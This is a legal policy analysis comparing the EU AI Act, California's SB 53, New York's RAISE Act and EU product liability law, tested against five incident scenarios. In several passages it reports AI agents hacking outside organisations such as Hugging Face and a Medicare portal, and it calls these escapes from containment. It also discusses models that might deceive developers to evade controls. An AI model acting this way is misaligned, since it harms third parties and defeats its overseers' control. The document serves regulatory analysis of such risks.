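The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and they give it no general power to harmonise human rights law. The AI Act therefore relies mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which allows common rules where differing national laws would obstruct trade. The GDPR rests on a separate treaty article about data protection.

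The Court of Justice has set limits on Article 114. In *Tobacco Advertising* (2000), it annulled an EU ban on most tobacco advertising. Marusvić, in *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, concludes from the case that lawmakers cannot use the article if their real aim is something else, such as public health, and the benefit to the market is incidental. Someone could make the same argument against an AI law whose real aim is to protect rights. The AI Act would probably survive that challenge, because some member states were already considering their own AI rules, and a developer selling one system in 27 countries would struggle to follow 27 different sets of rules.

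Basing the Act on Article 114 also limits what each country can do. Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, argues that the Act leaves national governments very little room to impose stricter duties on developers. Public bodies can still examine a system more thoroughly than the Act requires, or decide not to use it.

The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and it imposes stricter duties on riskier systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and harmful manipulation. "High-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams, are legal under certain conditions. Most other AI systems face few duties or none.

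Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. The developer must remove or reduce these risks through design where technically feasible, add controls for those it cannot remove, and give users the information they need. The risk that remains must be "judged to be acceptable". The Act does not say how much risk is acceptable, and for most stand-alone systems the developer assesses its own compliance.

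### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 also requires some organisations to assess a high-risk AI system before first using it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, who it could affect, how it could harm them, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then send the results to the national regulator. Gill-Pedro notes that the European Parliament had wanted the duty to cover every organisation using high-risk AI. Under the final text, an ordinary private employer can use a CV-sorting tool without this assessment.

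The GDPR's assessment can end with the data protection authority forbidding the plan, while Article 27 requires only notification. In *The European Union's AI Settlement*, the lawyer Ian Gauci therefore calls Article 27 "far less of a red light". The difference is smaller in practice, because systems that judge individual people nearly always use personal data and will therefore usually need the GDPR's assessment as well.

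### Duties for the largest models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission can designate other models, based on factors such as their capabilities and number of users. The definition of systemic risk, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole".

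Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. The European Commission names chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights among the risks. Only the last of these depends on the language of rights. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet the duties, and its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

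### The dates after the 2026 amendments

An amending regulation of 8 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Those for stand-alone systems had been due in August 2026 and those for AI in regulated products in August 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which the service updated in October 2026, gives the current dates:

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
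| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules; enforcement of the general-purpose duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including Article 27 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

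One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act too demanding on high-risk systems and calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly bought time.

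### Complaints and fines

Anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to the national regulator. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* points out that companies can complain as well as individuals, and need no particular interest in the case. An association worried about elections could therefore complain without identifying a voter who was manipulated. The regulator has to take the complaint into account, but the Act gives the complainant no compensation. The assumption in Recital 170 is that other laws already provide effective remedies. The Act does give people a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on a high-risk system for a decision that seriously affects them.

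Articles 99 and 101 set the maximum fines, which do not depend on proof of harm. In each case the higher figure applies, except for smaller companies:

- **€35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover** for prohibited practices.
- **€15 million or 3%** for most other violations, including those by developers of general-purpose models.
- **€7.5 million or 1%** for giving national regulators incorrect or misleading information.

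A general-purpose AI developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, compared with €400 million for the most serious GDPR violations. Refusing to hand over documents or provide access to a model could alone lead to that fine.

### The AI Office's first investigation

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers, and has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

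Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The OpenAI case is the Hugging Face intrusion (test case 3). In the Anthropic case, a model gained access to three organisations. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, explains that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

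The investigation may fail because the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers told reporters that the Act therefore does not cover the incidents. But under the amended text set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the exclusion does not apply to "testing in real world conditions". The AI Office could argue that a test became a real-world one when the agent reached another company's systems. The companies could reply that the phrase refers to planned trials, not accidental escapes. They would also find it harder to invoke the exclusion for a model already on sale in the EU.

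The AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). OpenAI's own review of its agents' behaviour covered billions of runs, so the AI Office will have to rely heavily on what companies tell it.

### Do product safety and fundamental rights fit together?

Almada and Petit (2025) argue in *The EU AI Act* that combining the two traditions can fail because they are structured differently. Product safety law sets requirements before a product goes on sale, and engineers turn them into standards that a laboratory can test products against. Rights cases usually come later, when a court decides whether someone was justified in interfering with a particular person's rights.

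Almada and Petit organise their argument around three themes from research on law and technology. The "pacing problem" is that technology changes faster than law. A safety standard for AI may be out of date by the time a committee finishes it, while one for toasters can last for decades. The "regulatory lens" is the way a law's categories affect what officials notice. An inspector looking for defective products might treat biased welfare decisions as a software fault and never ask whether the agency should automate them. "Path dependence" means that institutions tend to keep doing what they were built to do, and standards bodies know far more about electrical faults than about discrimination.

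Suppose a CV-sorting tool screens 10,000 men and 10,000 equally qualified women. It accepts 20% of the men and 17% of the women, so 300 fewer women than men get an interview. An engineer might regard the three-point gap as a small residual risk. A woman who missed an interview because of her sex could reply that the tool's good average performance doesn't resolve her complaint.

*Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* replies to this criticism by proposing tests for acceptable risk based on proportionality and on the safety-regulation principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under these tests, if the developer could cheaply reduce the gap from three points to one, leaving it at three would be unacceptable. Pavlidis also argues that rights have practical force in the Act because they work as legal thresholds and trigger particular procedures.

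These tests still need agreed methods. StandICT.eu, a project on technical standards, notes that there are many methods for deciding when a health or safety risk is acceptable, but that methods for other risks are lacking. According to VDE, a German engineering association, the new standard EN 18228 requires criteria for when risks to fundamental rights are acceptable.

Companies already assess risks to rights under the GDPR, so the concept of a risk to rights can guide precautions. Discrimination law still applies to a system that passes its safety assessment, so passing does not make a known violation lawful. Almada and Petit's criticism is therefore strongest if courts and regulators start treating a certificate of conformity as proof that a system respects people's rights.

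### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The two American laws focus on catastrophes and make little use of rights. SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, covers "frontier developers", defined as those that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million.

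SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
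- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must publish a plan for managing these risks and follow it. The plan must cover the company's internal use of its models and the security of models it has not released. The developer must also send the state summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers.

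New York passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought its thresholds and definitions close to California's. New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and sets up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amended law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

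The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. A budget bill included a moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. Companies have a reasonable argument for a single national rule, since 50 different definitions of a catastrophe would add cost without making anyone safer. But neither an executive order nor the FTC's proposed policy statement can repeal a state law. Both state laws remain valid unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

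### The White House accord

The federal government's approach to these risks is mostly voluntary. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, which the auditors might use, are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline.

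An outside auditor could find weaknesses that a company's own staff missed or tolerated. But the accord creates no penalty for ignoring the findings, and the FTC could act only if the broken commitment was deceptive.

### What liability law adds

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes companies pay for damage caused by their defective products. It explicitly covers software, including AI, and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

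The claimant does not have to be a customer, so the directive would protect the cyclist hit by a driverless van. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data. But it leaves out many of the losses that AI can cause:

- **Claimants:** only human beings can claim compensation for their own losses, so companies and public bodies cannot.
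- **Financial loss alone:** someone who loses a job because a chatbot invents a criminal record gets nothing for the lost wages.
- **Privacy and discrimination:** a violation of these rights is not damage under the directive.
- **Work property and data:** the directive excludes property used only for work, data used for work, and the defective product itself.

The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue a careless developer or user over a wider range of losses, including violations of fundamental rights. It withdrew the proposal in 2025.

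### The five test cases again

| Test case | AI Act | California and New York | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Medicare portal | Doubtful, because of the testing exclusion and the Australian victim | Probably no report due | A public agency cannot claim |
| 2. Philadelphia police tip | Too minor and outside the EU | No report due | No damage of the kind it covers |
| 3. Hugging Face | Under investigation | Probably no report due | A company cannot claim |
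| 4. Election manipulation | Covered, if the model poses systemic risk | Not covered | Not covered |
| 5. Poorly protected model | Probably not covered, because the developer never marketed it | Covered, if the model and developer are large enough | Not covered |

The Medicare and Hugging Face breaches (test cases 1 and 3) were cyberattacks by AI agents, one of the dangers SB 53 names. But neither is known to have injured anyone or caused anything near $1 billion in damage. The developers would have had to report the breaches only if the models had deceived them to get around their controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The state laws would therefore probably not have covered the two incidents that most clearly showed weak containment.

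The AI Act is strongest on the election (test case 4), because harmful manipulation is one of the systemic risks that developers must assess and reduce. The AI Office could fine a developer that ignored this risk, even if it could not identify any of the 50,000 voters who switched. The group running the fake personas might also violate the Act's ban on harmful manipulation, though a regulator would have to show that the deception caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A manipulated election does not count as a catastrophe under SB 53 because it involves no mass injury or property damage.

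The results are reversed for the poorly protected model (test case 5). The AI Act's duties apply only to models offered in the EU, and this developer uses its model only for its own research. SB 53 covers internal use, so a large developer would have to publish its approach to security and tell the state about the risk. However, the law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer could comply by truthfully describing weak protection and then following that description. Theft of the model would become a reportable incident only once it had led to death or injury.

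Each law still draws on the older foundations. The AI Act's turnover-based fines, impact assessments and requirement that companies document their compliance come from the GDPR. SB 53 resembles the deception test because it prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk and requires developers to keep their published commitments. It also removes one weakness of that test by requiring large developers to make commitments, which the state can enforce without finding a consumer who relied on them.

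### The case against public-risk regulation

Critics can say that some of the thresholds are vague and others arbitrary. "Acceptable" residual risk could mean many things until regulators or courts define it. SB 53's figures are clearer, but an incident that seriously injures 51 people could count as a catastrophe, while one that kills 40 would not unless it also caused enough property damage. Computing power is also a poor measure of danger, because a small model trained on biological data could be more dangerous than a large general one. A company with billions in investment but less than $500 million in revenue does not have to publish a plan.

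Fixed thresholds tell companies in advance whether a law applies to them, and legislators can update the thresholds. The Commission's power to designate further models deals better with small but dangerous models, provided the Commission learns about such models in time.

Dependence on disclosure is harder to fix, because the developer decides where to look for incidents and writes the first account of them. OpenAI took weeks to document the Medicare breach, and a 72-hour or 15-day reporting deadline doesn't help if nobody has noticed the incident. Whistleblowers and outside auditors can help, but California exempts incident reports from public records requests, so outsiders will struggle to check how the state responds.

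These laws also do little for victims. SB 53 lets only the attorney general seek its penalties for safety violations, and fines under the AI Act do not go to the people harmed. If Hugging Face complained to the AI Office, OpenAI could be fined up to 3% of its turnover, but Hugging Face would still have to sue under ordinary law to recover the cost of repairing its systems.
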